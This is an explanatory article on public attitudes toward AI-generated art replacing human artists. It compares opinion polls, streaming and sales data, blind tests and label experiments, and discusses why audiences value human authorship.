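# Public attitudes toward AI-generated art replacing human artists, and why polls and market uptake can diverge

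## What replacement means, and what can count as evidence of what people want

AI-generated art is pictures, music, writing and film that generative AI systems produce. These systems are machine-learning models that take an instruction, called a prompt, and return new content, which *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* (George and Bjorklund, 2025) lists as text, images, videos or sounds. *AI-generated music rocks the music industry* (Clayton, 2026) describes programs such as Suno that let users make almost any kind of song from a simple prompt. According to *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* (Béchard and Kreiman), generative AI systems now also produce three-dimensional models, dance choreography and architectural designs.

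Developers train these systems on very large collections of existing human pictures, recordings or texts, adjusting a model's internal numbers until its output follows the patterns in them. Much of that material is under copyright. Some developers license what they use (Béchard and Kreiman report that the video company Moonvalley trains only on licensed data), but many artists object that nobody asked their permission.

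Many people tell pollsters that they dislike AI-generated art and do not want it to replace human artists. Meanwhile, consumers and firms are using more of it. Whether these facts conflict depends on what the pollsters asked, what the buyers chose, and what people mean by loosely used words such as "replacement".

### AI-generated work, AI-assisted work and replacement

A work is AI-generated if a generative AI system produced most of its content, and AI-assisted if a person made it using AI for some of the steps. Amazon applies this distinction when it requires authors who self-publish through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, but not AI assistance. Under KDP's *Content Guidelines*, text that an AI tool wrote counts as AI-generated even if the author then edits it substantially. Text that the author wrote and an AI tool corrected is AI-assisted,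 as is a book that a writer brainstormed with a chatbot and then wrote alone.

American copyright law uses a different standard. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, concluded that copyright protects the output of generative AI only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. A person can meet that standard by creatively modifying the output, but not by prompting alone. A cover picture that an author generated with AI and then reworked by hand could therefore count as AI-generated at Amazon and still carry some copyright. The human's contribution also mattered to the 150 US residents whom Béchard and Kreiman asked whether people who make art with AI are artists. The most common answer was yes, but only if they give the system significant guidance. A pollster who asks about "AI art" without specifying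 how much the human contributed leaves respondents to imagine different things.

Replacement is the use of AI-generated work where someone would otherwise have hired, bought from or listened to a human artist. It is hard to observe because it depends on what would have happened without the AI-generated work. A café owner who generates a drawing for her menu has replaced an illustrator if she would otherwise have paid one, but not if she would have printed the menu without a drawing. Availability, the amount of work on offer, is much easier to count, but a song that nobody streams has not taken listeners from any musician. Uptake is actual use or purchase by consumers or firms. It is necessary for replacement but doesn't prove it, since the café owner uses the generated drawing in both cases. The definition also excludes jobs lost to AI-assisted work, such as when an illustrator uses AI to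 do three people's jobs, which may put two colleagues out of work.

### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what people say they like, want or would do. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the second idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, if a person picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, the observer infers that X is at least as good as Y for that person. Under a consistency rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y and leave X on another occasion when both are available.

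An observer who applies this rule needs to know what the chooser thought the options were. The philosopher Francesco Guala calls preferences "belief-dependent dispositions", meaning that how people tend to choose depends on what they believe. A listener who wrongly believes that a singer is human has, from her point of view, chosen a human singer. Choices also cannot reveal some preferences at all. For example, nobody in a shop can choose between a country with many working illustrators and one with few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one way to learn about such preferences is to ask people.

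People's choices can be a poor guide to what they want, even when they have the facts. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative ones, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five conditions under which the two tend to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that come at different times. Their evidence on passive choice comes from retirement plans at four companies. Six months after being hired, 25 to 43 percent of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 percent when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. The employees' wishes are unlikely to have differed that much. A playlist that keeps playing until someone stops it is a similar default.

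What people say is also imperfect evidence of what they want. The wording of a question can steer the answer, some respondents say what sounds decent, and people can express a wish without having to give anything up for it.

### The kinds of evidence

An attitude poll asks people whether they think something is good or bad, or whether the law should allow it. It is the most direct way to learn how public opinion divides, and it reaches people who never buy art. But it gives little idea of what respondents would give up for their opinions, or whether they would recognise AI work if they encountered it.

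Pollsters can also ask people how they would feel if they found out that AI had made something. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reported on seven such scenarios for the Pew Research Center. Reactions to all seven leaned negative, although many Americans expressed no opinion. Béchard and Kreiman asked respondents to name a favourite work of art and then imagine learning that AI had created it with no human involved; 62 percent said they would like it less. Such questions ask people to predict their feelings about an event that has not happened, and some of the events are impossible, since one of the works named was *The Starry Night*. The answers are good evidence that people care who made a work, but they are weak predictions of behaviour.

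In a blind test, people judge works without knowing who or what made them. In a large one run on a blog in 2024, readers looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and said which ones a human had made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most respondents also named a favourite. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made picture, slightly below the 52 percent expected from a random pick, and four in five of those who did believed that a human had made it.

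Nobody had told these people which pictures were AI-generated or asked them to avoid AI work, so the result isn't evidence of hypocrisy. A blind test shows whether viewers like how a work looks and whether it can pass as human-made, but not whether they would accept it once they knew its origin. The selection also helped AI, since people who make AI art had submitted the AI pictures and the organiser had screened out those with obvious defects.

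In a label experiment, unlike a blind test, researchers tell participants that a work is by a human or by an AI. They vary the label on the same work, so a difference in the ratings must come from the label. Chen and colleagues reanalysed one such experiment with ten poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT. Some participants read that named poets had written the poems, and others read that an AI program had. The first group rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality. Researchers call the drop in ratings when people learn of AI authorship the disclosure penalty. Some of the difference here may be due to the poets' fame, because the human label included a well-known name. Labels in experiments are also hard to miss, whereas much of the art that people see online has none.

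A labelled rating can be as honest as a blind one, and need not reflect prejudice. Beshears and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which people buy Coke although they prefer the taste of Pepsi in blind tests. They allow that this may not be a mistake if drinking from a Coke bottle makes those people feel good. Similarly, if someone buys a painting partly because a person painted it, a blind test leaves out part of what they are paying for.

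People give up nothing to rate a work, so ratings do not show how much they value its maker. To measure that, researchers have people choose with real money and estimate their willingness to pay, the most a person would give up, in money or time, to get something. Play money is not an adequate substitute, as in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' social media feeds. Participants divided ten coins among posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. This made them prioritize, but the allocations still count as stated preferences in the study, and the revealed preferences come from the posts they engaged with in a mock feed. Measuring both in the same people would also be a good design for studies of art. Experiments with real money are limited too, because the stakes are usually small and participants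 know that a researcher is watching.

Sales and listening data record what people did outside any study, often for millions of them at once. They do not record what those people believed or, usually, which options they saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) distinguishes between what online news readers said they liked, what the recommender system showed them, and what they clicked. Among 698 users, the category a person clicked most was among their stated interests 77 percent of the time, but the overall match between stated interests and clicks was only moderate. Music figures are even harder to interpret, because a track in an automatic playlist can be streamed without anyone having picked it. Even deliberate use does not amount to approval. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students on TikTok and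 Instagram and concluded that active users of a platform may prefer it not to exist.

The number of works released measures only supply. Euronews' *Исследование* (2026), a Russian-language news report, said that almost 40 percent of the music released worldwide in July 2026 involved AI. "Involved" can cover both a song generated entirely from a prompt and one that a band wrote and then cleaned up with an AI tool. The figure also doesn't measure how many people listened. When making a song takes only one prompt, a single account can release many songs that nobody plays.

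When firms adopt AI-generated art, managers are making a choice with real money. A publisher's use of an AI-generated cover is evidence of what the publisher expects about cost, speed and readers' reactions. Readers choose among books, but they can't choose a book's cover separately. One can infer a firm's preferences, in the formal sense, from its purchases, but those preferences are not its customers' tastes.

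### Four acts by one listener

Suppose that Marta, who manages a dental practice, tells a pollster on Monday that AI should not replace musicians. On Tuesday she streams a playlist of quiet piano music that includes one unlabeled AI-generated track. On Wednesday she pays a few dollars for an AI-generated picture of a smiling family for the practice's newsletter. On Friday she signs a petition asking AI companies to get artists' consent before training on their work.

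The pollster asked what should happen to musicians in general, and none of Marta's purchases could answer that. On Tuesday she decided only to let the music play. The stream shows only that she didn't find the AI track bad enough to skip, and if she thought about the pianist at all, she assumed it was a person. On Wednesday she was spending her employer's money on a picture that few patients would look at closely, and her choice shows that it was good enough for that purpose at that price. Friday's petition is about how companies obtain their training material. Someone can want artists to have the right to refuse and still be content to use pictures from a system trained on work by artists who agreed.

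By the weak axiom, Marta would contradict herself if she faced the same options twice and chose differently, but no two of these acts involved the same options. Wednesday is slightly at odds with Monday if she would otherwise have bought a stock photograph, because she then replaced a photographer in a small way two days after objecting to the replacement of musicians. If the newsletter would otherwise have gone out without a picture, she replaced no one. Suppose instead that Marta said she would rather listen to people, but kept picking the AI track when the streaming service labelled it and offered a comparable human recording beside it at no extra cost. That would be a reason to doubt what she said.

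Arguments about AI art often rest on one of two inferences. Some people infer from sales that the public accepts AI art. This follows only if buyers know what they are buying and could have chosen comparable human work, and a firm's purchase doesn't show that its customers consent. Others infer from polls showing opposition that AI art will fail. This follows only if the objectors can recognise AI work and will pay or search to avoid it. The choice must also be theirs, and often a record label, publisher or marketing department has already made it.

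## What surveys find when they ask about AI and artists

Most polls about AI-generated art use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up online to answer surveys. Polling companies can weight the answers to match the country's mix of ages, races and voting records, but they can't correct for everything else that leads people to join, such as spending a lot of time online, which may well affect their views of AI. The Pew Research Center recruits its panel by drawing US home addresses at random, so nearly every adult has a chance of being invited. Where polls disagree about Americans, Pew's figures deserve the most weight, although only two of its seven scenarios concern art.

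### A painting or song that turns out to be AI-made

From 9 to 15 June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults to "imagine you see a painting you really like" and later find out that AI had made it. They could say they would like it more, like it less, or not change their view. Kennedy reports that 49 percent would like the painting less and 48 percent would not change their view. For a song, 38 percent would like it less and 58 percent would not change their view.

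The song bothered fewer people than anything else Pew asked about. By comparison, 41 percent would feel worse about a customer service exchange if they learned they had been talking to a chatbot, and 71 percent would like a political candidate less if AI had helped write a speech.

The "no change" answers don't show that respondents approve of AI replacing artists. Pew asked only whether they would still like a work they already liked after learning that AI made it. Someone can still enjoy a song after learning this and want record companies to hire singers.

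Opinion on the painting was split almost evenly overall but differed widely by age and race. Among adults under 30, 66 percent would like the painting less, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures are 53 and 26 percent. White (54 percent) and Asian (49 percent) adults were more likely than Hispanic (40 percent) and Black (34 percent) adults to say they would like the painting less.

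Béchard and Kreiman got a stronger reaction from 150 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Asked how they would feel if AI had made their favourite work, 62 percent said they would like it less, 32 percent said their feelings would not change, and nearly 5 percent said they would like it more. The question may explain part of the difference from Pew, since people care more about a favourite work than about a painting they happen to like, and Béchard and Kreiman's question ruled out any human involvement. Chance may also explain part of it. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random.

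The small survey is more useful on a question the bigger polls skipped, which is whether people who make art with AI are artists. Forty-two percent said yes if they guide the AI heavily, 13 percent said yes outright, 31 percent said no, and 13 percent were unsure. If Béchard and Kreiman had offered only "yes" and "no", those 42 percent would have had to pick a side, and the share saying no could have been anywhere from 31 to 73 percent.

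### Music in eight countries

Deezer, a French music streaming service, pays the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people a year in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Deezer (2025) published the first results, and *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported the second set in November 2026.

In 2026, 69 percent of respondents believed that fully AI-generated music threatens the livelihood of current and future artists, about the same as in 2025 (70 percent). A majority in each of the eight countries held this view. The share who thought AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music production rose from 64 to 67 percent, and the share who expected more low-quality, generic music on streaming platforms rose from 51 to 54 percent. Eighty percent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, the same as in 2025.

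The answers about livelihoods and creativity are beliefs about consequences. A person can think that AI threatens musicians' incomes without minding much, just as people kept streaming music even though they knew it was closing record shops. The question about creativity is also easy to agree with, because it is only about what *could* happen.

Two other questions come closer to measuring what people will tolerate. Fifty-four percent found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45 percent found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that in the German part of the survey, 57 percent would object if their favourite act used a voice other than its own, slightly more than the 54 percent who objected to a whole song with little human involvement.

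People can want AI music labeled without objecting to it. The 80 percent who asked for labels wanted them on AI-assisted music too, including the kind of studio work that almost half of respondents accept. Some presumably want to avoid such songs, and others may just be curious about how musicians made them. When Ipsos asked Germans what they would like to know, the most common answer, at 48 percent, was how the musicians had used AI.

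The share of respondents who said fully AI-generated songs should not appear in the main charts alongside human-made ones rose from 52 percent in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026. But people who hold that view don't necessarily want AI songs banned from all charts. In Germany, 33 percent wanted no place for them in the charts, 27 percent wanted separate AI charts, 24 percent would allow them with a clear label, and 6 percent would treat them like any other song.

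People are less consistent about what they would do themselves. Among streaming users in the eight countries, 61 percent said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 43 percent said they would skip such a song. The shares total more than 100 percent, so a few people must have said both. They may have been thinking of trying a song everyone is talking about in one case and hearing an unknown song in a playlist in the other. In a Morning Consult poll of 2,244 American adults (Malay Mail, 2025), just over half were willing to listen to AI music, even from a favourite artist.

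Opinion differs between countries, and in the United States it has changed quickly. The share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool to help musicians create music fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 percent, and the share who expect it to play a significant role in music creation fell by 11 points, to 51 percent. Americans had been unusually optimistic in 2025, but a year later both figures were within two points of the combined results for all eight countries.

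In Brazil, 61 percent call AI a valuable tool, compared with 35 percent across the eight countries. The French worry most about creativity (76 percent) and are the most likely to want labels, with 88 percent wanting them on fully AI-generated music and 90 percent on AI-assisted music. In Japan, 46 percent say they have never listened to fully AI-generated music, compared with 32 percent overall.

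Hearing more AI music does not seem to have made Germans warm to it. The share who think they have heard a fully AI-generated song rose from 36 to 50 percent in a year, while the share who expect such music to become popular fell from 46 to 33 percent. The Brazilian results could suggest the opposite, since Brazilians are also the most likely to believe they have heard AI music.

Deezer has a commercial interest in this subject. It applied for two patents on AI detection in December 2024, and Music Business Worldwide reports that Billboard uses Deezer's system to identify AI-generated songs on its charts. On the day the 2026 results came out, Terroy (2026) reported in *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* that Deezer would let listeners remove fully AI-generated songs from search results starting in December.

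The survey's design may also have raised the demand for labels. In 2025, Ipsos began with a listening test that nearly everyone failed, and 52 percent of respondents felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference. If the question about labels came next, they had a fresh reason to say yes. That year's sample also left out people over 65, the group that minds AI art least in Pew's data.

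Even so, Deezer published results that do little to support its sales pitch. In 2026, 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45 percent in 2025. Polls with other sponsors have also found strong demand for disclosure. Stat Significant's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies?* cites a February 2025 YouGov poll in which 86 percent said creators should disclose using AI in media production.

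### Film, from subtitles to actors

The polling company YouGov has asked about film in more detail than anyone has asked about music. For *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), it asked 1,106 US citizens from an opt-in panel whether it was "acceptable or unacceptable for filmmakers to use artificial intelligence" in each of 15 ways. It asked again in April 2026, this time surveying 1,082 citizens, for *AI Usage* (2026). The table shows the percentages for twelve of the uses. In each pair of figures, the remaining respondents were not sure.

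| Use of AI | Acceptable, Oct 2025 | Unacceptable, Oct 2025 | Acceptable, Apr 2026 | Unacceptable, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for subtitles | 64 | 17 | 65 | 22 |
| Generating visual effects | 61 | 21 | 63 | 22 |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52 | 27 | 55 | 28 |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45 | 34 | 47 | 32 |
| De-aging an actor | 38 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Composing the musical score | 37 | 44 | 36 | 47 |
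| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33 | 42 | 36 | 44 |
| Writing the script | 25 | 57 | 33 | 50 |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18 | 59 | 20 | 55 |
| Making a whole film without human actors or writers | 18 | 63 | 23 | 57 |
| Giving an AI character a role that a human would normally play | 18 | 65 | 22 | 62 |
| Replacing all actors with AI-generated characters | 11 | 75 | 14 | 71 |

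Respondents' answers depend on more than the number of jobs at stake. In 2025, 61 percent accepted the use of AI to generate visual effects, even though studios that do this may stop hiring the artists who make them. Few viewers could name an effects artist, and Stat Significant, a newsletter about data on popular culture, suggests that people are most protective of the parts of a film they understand and feel attached to, such as acting and writing.

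Wording explains at least some of the pattern. "Replacing all actors" names the people who would lose their work, while "generating visual effects" mentions nobody. Two items come close to testing this directly. In 2025, only 42 percent of respondents called it unacceptable for AI to generate all of a film's visuals and sound from a human-written script, but 75 percent of the same sample objected to replacing all actors. A film generated that way would also have no human actors, and probably no camera crew or composer. Some respondents may not have realized this, since a quarter were not sure how to answer the longer question. A clean test would ask half the sample about "replacing all visual effects artists" instead of "generating visual effects" and compare the two halves.

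Age matters here too, but not in the same way as in Pew's results. In October 2025, 60 percent of Americans under 30 objected to an AI-composed score, compared with 39 percent of those aged 65 and over. Objections to replacing all actors were almost as common in the oldest group (80 percent) as in the youngest (84 percent), and least common among people aged 30 to 44 (64 percent). Older Americans seem comfortable with AI as a technique but not with films without actors. Party made a difference only for some uses. Fifty-seven percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats accepted AI voiceover narration, but 76 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats opposed replacing all actors.

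### How the answer depends on the question

Broad questions about AI and the arts divide respondents more than questions about replacing people do. In August 2025, 42 percent of US citizens in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) thought AI had had a negative impact on "creative culture", which included fashion, art, music, film, television and games. Thirty-two percent thought the impact was positive, and the rest saw none or didn't know. In Britain, *Do Britons care if a film uses artificial intelligence?* (Pheby, 2025) reported that 48 percent found it acceptable for filmmakers to use AI and 39 percent did not. Two respondents can give opposite answers to that question without disagreeing, if one pictures subtitles and the other pictures a synthetic lead actress.

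Mixed feelings also make opinion hard to sum up in a single verdict. Even among artists surveyed for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), 62 percent agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45 percent agreed that the models are a positive development in art, and 22 percent agreed with both statements. Expecting AI to do well is different from approving of it. In another YouGov poll, 52 percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as good as professionals at creating visual art within a decade.

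According to Stat Significant, people who had no opinion about AI in film took sides once YouGov named particular uses. So some "no opinion" answers probably mean that the question was too vague. Others reflect real indifference or doubt, because between 14 and 25 percent of respondents were still unsure about each of the 15 uses in October 2025. People also choose a neutral option when a survey offers one. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans how they view businesses' use of AI to create advertisements, 49 percent were negative, 19 percent were positive and 32 percent were neutral. One could accurately report either that half the public does not object, by combining the neutral and positive answers, or that critics outnumber supporters by more than two to one, by leaving out the neutral answers.

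People are also more likely to call a use of AI unacceptable than to say it would put them off. In YouGov's October poll, 65 percent called it unacceptable for an AI character to play a role normally played by a human. A smaller share, 53 percent, said an AI-generated character in a live-action film would decrease their interest in watching it, while 26 percent said their interest would not change, 6 percent said it would increase, and 15 percent were not sure. A study by the market research firm National Research Group with the trade publication TheWrap found a wider gap. Almost three in five people said it would be unacceptable for a studio to release a film with a script that AI had written from scratch. Yet for every type of content in the study, the largest group said AI would not affect their interest.

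When respondents are asked what is acceptable, they judge a filmmaker's conduct, and they can condemn it whether or not they would ever have bought a ticket. A question about interest requires them to predict their own behaviour, which also depends on the story, the cast and what else is showing.

Comparisons between art forms are just as sensitive to wording. Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) describes a poll released in November 2026 by the Russian streaming service KION Music and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail. The 59 percent in the headline are respondents who said that people in creative professions should not use AI in their work. Respondents were most willing to allow AI in architecture (33 percent) and film (32 percent), followed by music (25 percent), visual art (18 percent), literature (11 percent) and theatre (10 percent).

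Béchard and Kreiman's respondents put the art forms in nearly the opposite order. They rated digital art the most acceptable for AI to create, closely followed by poetry and fiction, and rated podcasts, television and films among the least acceptable. Americans and Russians may hold different views, but the questions also differed. The Russian poll's question was about using AI within a field, which in film could mean cleaning up the sound. Béchard and Kreiman asked which kinds of art AI could acceptably create, which suggests AI making a whole film. YouGov's American respondents accepted AI effects but rejected AI films, so people with similar opinions could have produced both orders.

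The Russian figures need caution for other reasons. Sostav, a marketing trade site, does not give the sample size or explain how the sponsors found respondents, and one of the sponsors sells music. The finding that 93 percent want AI-generated content marked in some way agrees with polls elsewhere, but 63 percent of the same respondents would not pay more for work made entirely by people.

### The majority view and where it is heading

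None of these polls included a direct question about whether AI should replace human artists. YouGov's question about replacing all actors comes closest, and the opposition was so large that bias from an opt-in panel could hardly account for the majority. Majorities also opposed AI-written scripts in 2025 and, across the eight countries Deezer surveyed, full tracks made with little human involvement. Most people who answer such polls therefore seem not to want AI to take over the central creative role in a film or a song. But the polls don't show that most Americans would turn against a work on learning that AI had made it. In Pew's survey, which has the best sample, just under half said they would turn against a painting, and well under half said the same about a song.

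Labeling AI-generated work has the widest support of all. In polls with different sponsors, wordings and countries, about 80 percent or more of respondents want labels, including many who do not object to AI in the arts.

There is less evidence on trends, and most of it concerns music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that a net score for AI in music from Luminate, a music and entertainment analytics company, fell from minus 13 to minus 20 between May and November 2025. A negative score means that more people feel uncomfortable with AI in music than comfortable. The score fell especially sharply among younger listeners, while about a third of respondents were indifferent. Together with the American results from Deezer and Ipsos, this makes it likely that opinion of AI music in the United States worsened between 2025 and 2026. Across Deezer's eight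 countries, most attitudes changed by only a few points. Stenziano's Ipsos article, *What creators and marketers should know about mixed attitudes on AI art*, says that people have also become more sensitive about AI in film and literature, but gives no figures.

YouGov's film polls do not show the same souring. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Americans who accepted an AI-written script rose from 25 to 33 percent, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Most of the other changes could be chance. The share who were not sure fell for 11 of the 15 uses of AI, so some people may have been making up their minds, for or against. But the share may also have fallen because each respondent in April saw only ten of the uses, picked at random, and so had more patience to decide. In both polls, 53 percent said an AI-generated character would decrease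 their interest in a film.

Luminate did not ask why listeners' views had changed. Audrey Schomer, who wrote its report, suggests that musicians' campaigns against AI may have influenced their fans, and that young people may be tired of AI or worried about finding work. The last two explanations have little to do with music. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it more negatively, so some of the growing dislike of AI songs may come from a dislike of AI in general.

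## Authenticity: why it matters to audiences who made a work

Pew asked Americans to imagine learning that AI had made a painting they liked, and 49 percent said they would like it less. The painting itself would be the same, so they were reacting to its origin. People often express this reaction by saying that AI art is not authentic, but they can mean different things by that.

In this context, a work is authentic if it has the kind of origin its audience cares about. Some people care about honest credit, meaning that the singer named on a record sang on it. Others want a song to express something a person felt or lived through. Still others value a work for the time or skill it took to make.

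### Two identical recordings

Suppose a singer called Ines writes a song after her brother's death and spends three weeks recording it. A man then types "sad song about a brother" into a music generator and, by coincidence, gets a recording that sounds exactly the same as hers.

If both recordings are credited accurately, they are equally authentic in the sense of honest credit. The generated one would fail this standard only if the man released it as a singer's work. Human recordings can fail it too. In 1990 the pop duo Milli Vanilli lost a Grammy after their producer admitted that other people had sung on their records, although the music had not changed. Accurate labels would fully answer complaints about false credit, and some of the 80 percent who want labels on AI music may want nothing more.

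Labelling a song doesn't make it an expression of someone's feelings. Ines's recording is evidence that somebody grieved in this way and found these words for it, and a listener who has lost a brother may feel less alone for hearing it. The generated recording has the same words, but nobody was using them to tell anyone about a death. The difference isn't always this clear. Ines might be a professional who writes about griefs she has never had. The man might have typed in two pages about his own brother and rejected ninety versions before one felt right, in which case the song expresses some of his own feelings.

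The recordings also differ in effort. Ines spent three weeks on hers, after years of learning to sing, and the man spent a minute on his. But more effort doesn't always make a work more expressive. An improviser can record something heartfelt in a single take, and an engineer can spend a year building a system that produces songs about nothing in particular. Someone who admires singing as a skill, as others admire gymnastics, has a reason to prefer Ines's recording even if he has no interest in her brother.

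A listener who values the human-made file and the generated one equally is not wrong about how they sound. Any claim that he would lose something if only the generated file existed needs an argument to support it.

### Whether a loss that nobody hears is a loss

The argument is that people value some art partly because it puts them in touch with the person who made it. On this view, AI-generated work cannot do that, however good it sounds, even if audiences believe it does. So when it replaces art of this kind, audiences lose something they value, even if none of them notices.

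Who made a work matters to audiences only for some art. People rarely wonder who designed their wallpaper, typefaces or waiting-room chairs, and they enjoy sunsets, which nobody made. Guests may lose nothing when a hotel generates its lobby music, even if musicians do. Fans who have followed a songwriter's life through five albums have more to lose. Human authorship can also matter when the author is unknown. A visitor to a cathedral may be moved that somebody carved the faces on the choir stalls without having any idea who it was.

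Another objection to the claim that AI-generated work cannot put an audience in touch with a person is that people wrote the songs in the training data and a person wrote the prompt. The training songs do record many people's feelings, but none of those people meant anything by the generated song, and a listener can't learn from it what happened to any of them. The prompt supports the objection better, because the claim weakens as a person directs more of the result, and it fails for much AI-assisted work. The claim holds best for a song that someone generated from one line and released without changes.

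The deepest disagreement is over whether a listener who falsely believes a singer is human, and never finds out, has lost anything. The listener has lost nothing if only the feel of an experience matters, but most people don't judge friendship by that standard. A woman who discovers that someone paid her closest friend to keep her company will probably conclude that she never had the friendship, not that she lost it on the day she found out. A fan who learns that a beloved singer does not exist can reason the same way. People who think that only felt experience counts will reject both conclusions, and no experiment on art can settle the disagreement.

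Even if all this is true, it may not explain why people object. Perhaps they just dislike machines, and talk about human contact because it sounds more respectable. If so, we would expect them to find faults in AI work that aren't there, or to mark it down because they want humans to be special, and researchers can look for both.

### What people can tell without a label

The most widely quoted blind test comes from Deezer's 2025 survey. Ipsos played 9,000 people three tracks, two AI-generated and one by human musicians, and 97 percent failed to say correctly which were which. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock samples, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Three rock samples are a narrow basis for Deezer's headline that 97 percent of people "can't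 tell the difference" between AI and human music.

Deezer did not explain the scoring. If listeners had to get all three tracks right, someone who identified two of them counted as a failure. But a person who flipped a coin for each track would pass 12.5 percent of the time, and only 3 percent of the listeners passed, so something must have misled them. They may have assumed that most music is human. A listener who heard no difference but called four tracks in five human would pass about 3 percent of the time. Or the old recording may have sounded strange to people used to modern production. The test included only one human track, so it can't show which explanation is right.

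The blog test of 50 pictures, reported in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (Alexander, 2024), is more informative. Chen and colleagues later calculated that respondents labelled 63 percent of the human pictures and 42 percent of the AI pictures as human, so they could tell the difference, but not well. Many relied on style. Alexander, who ran the test, estimated that if each style had equal numbers of human and AI pictures, respondents would call 75 percent of the nineteenth-century-style pictures human, but only 31 percent of the digital ones. Sixty percent thought that AI had made *The Apotheosis of Homer*, which Ingres painted in 1827. Its Greek lettering looks like gibberish to an English reader, and garbled text was a well-known flaw of AI pictures.

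The average score was about 61 percent, but professional artists scored 66 percent, and those who hated AI art scored 68 percent. Five people got 49 of the 50 right. One AI picture of a ruined gateway bothered an artist friend of Alexander's because its ornaments looked rich at a glance but made no sense when she looked closely. Viewers like her dislike AI art partly because of what is in the picture. Alexander had screened out obvious defects, so AI images were easier to spot in ordinary life at the time than in his test. Generators have improved since, which has probably made AI images harder to spot.

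The newsletter writer Max Read objected that the test measured people's reactions to a series of image files without context, not to art. Lantz agrees in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*. A Basquiat canvas has a size, a surface and a history that a small picture on a screen leaves out, which is a good reason not to conclude that AI has equalled Basquiat. But people see many pictures on screens without context, and the test is a fair guide to how they respond to those.

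Respondents did not find the AI pictures less attractive. The two most popular favourites were AI-made, as were six of the top ten. But respondents tended to believe that a person had made their favourite picture. Chen and colleagues found that 77 percent believed this of their own favourite, compared with 55 percent of other respondents judging the same pictures. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. People may take their own enjoyment as a sign of a human maker, or they may enjoy a picture more because they already believe a person made it. Some quality in the picture, such as an air of intention, may also prompt both the enjoyment and the belief. The data cannot separate these explanations.

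Poems produced a similar result. In the poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, another 230 participants rated the poems without labels and then guessed who had written them. They guessed right 47.3 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They rated the quality of ChatGPT's poems at an average of 5.30 out of 7, against 4.18 for the human poems, perhaps partly because Chaucer and T. S. Eliot are difficult on a first reading. Each extra point participants gave a poem raised the chance that they would call it human by 11.5 percentage points, even though the better-rated poems were mostly ChatGPT's.

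People can recognize AI art and still like how it looks. *Judging AI-generated paintings* describes an experiment in which viewers saw AI and human paintings in pairs, without labels. The viewers identified the AI paintings more often than chance, and preferred them to the human ones.

### What a label changes

For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, the largest set of label experiments on writing. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants typically rated a short poem or story by ChatGPT that was labeled as either AI or human work. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business reports in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent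 across the experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024.

The researchers repeatedly tried to remove the penalty for stories labeled as AI-written. They varied whether the narration was in first or third person and whether the characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots. They also had people read an article about AI's emotional abilities beforehand, and gave the AI a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. In the last experiment, they replaced ChatGPT's stories with prize-winning ones by human writers, and the AI label still lowered the ratings.

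Raj and his colleagues attribute the penalty to authenticity. Readers who believed AI was involved found the writing less authentic, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower ratings. That fits the argument about human contact, but it is weaker evidence than the penalty itself, because the researchers randomly assigned only the labels, not how authentic the writing felt to readers. A reader who dislikes a story may rate it lower on every question, including authenticity.

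A penalty of 6.2 percent is also modest. It would lower a story's score from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7, which suggests that AI authorship doesn't ruin a work for most readers. But because the penalty is an average, a few readers may still mind a great deal.

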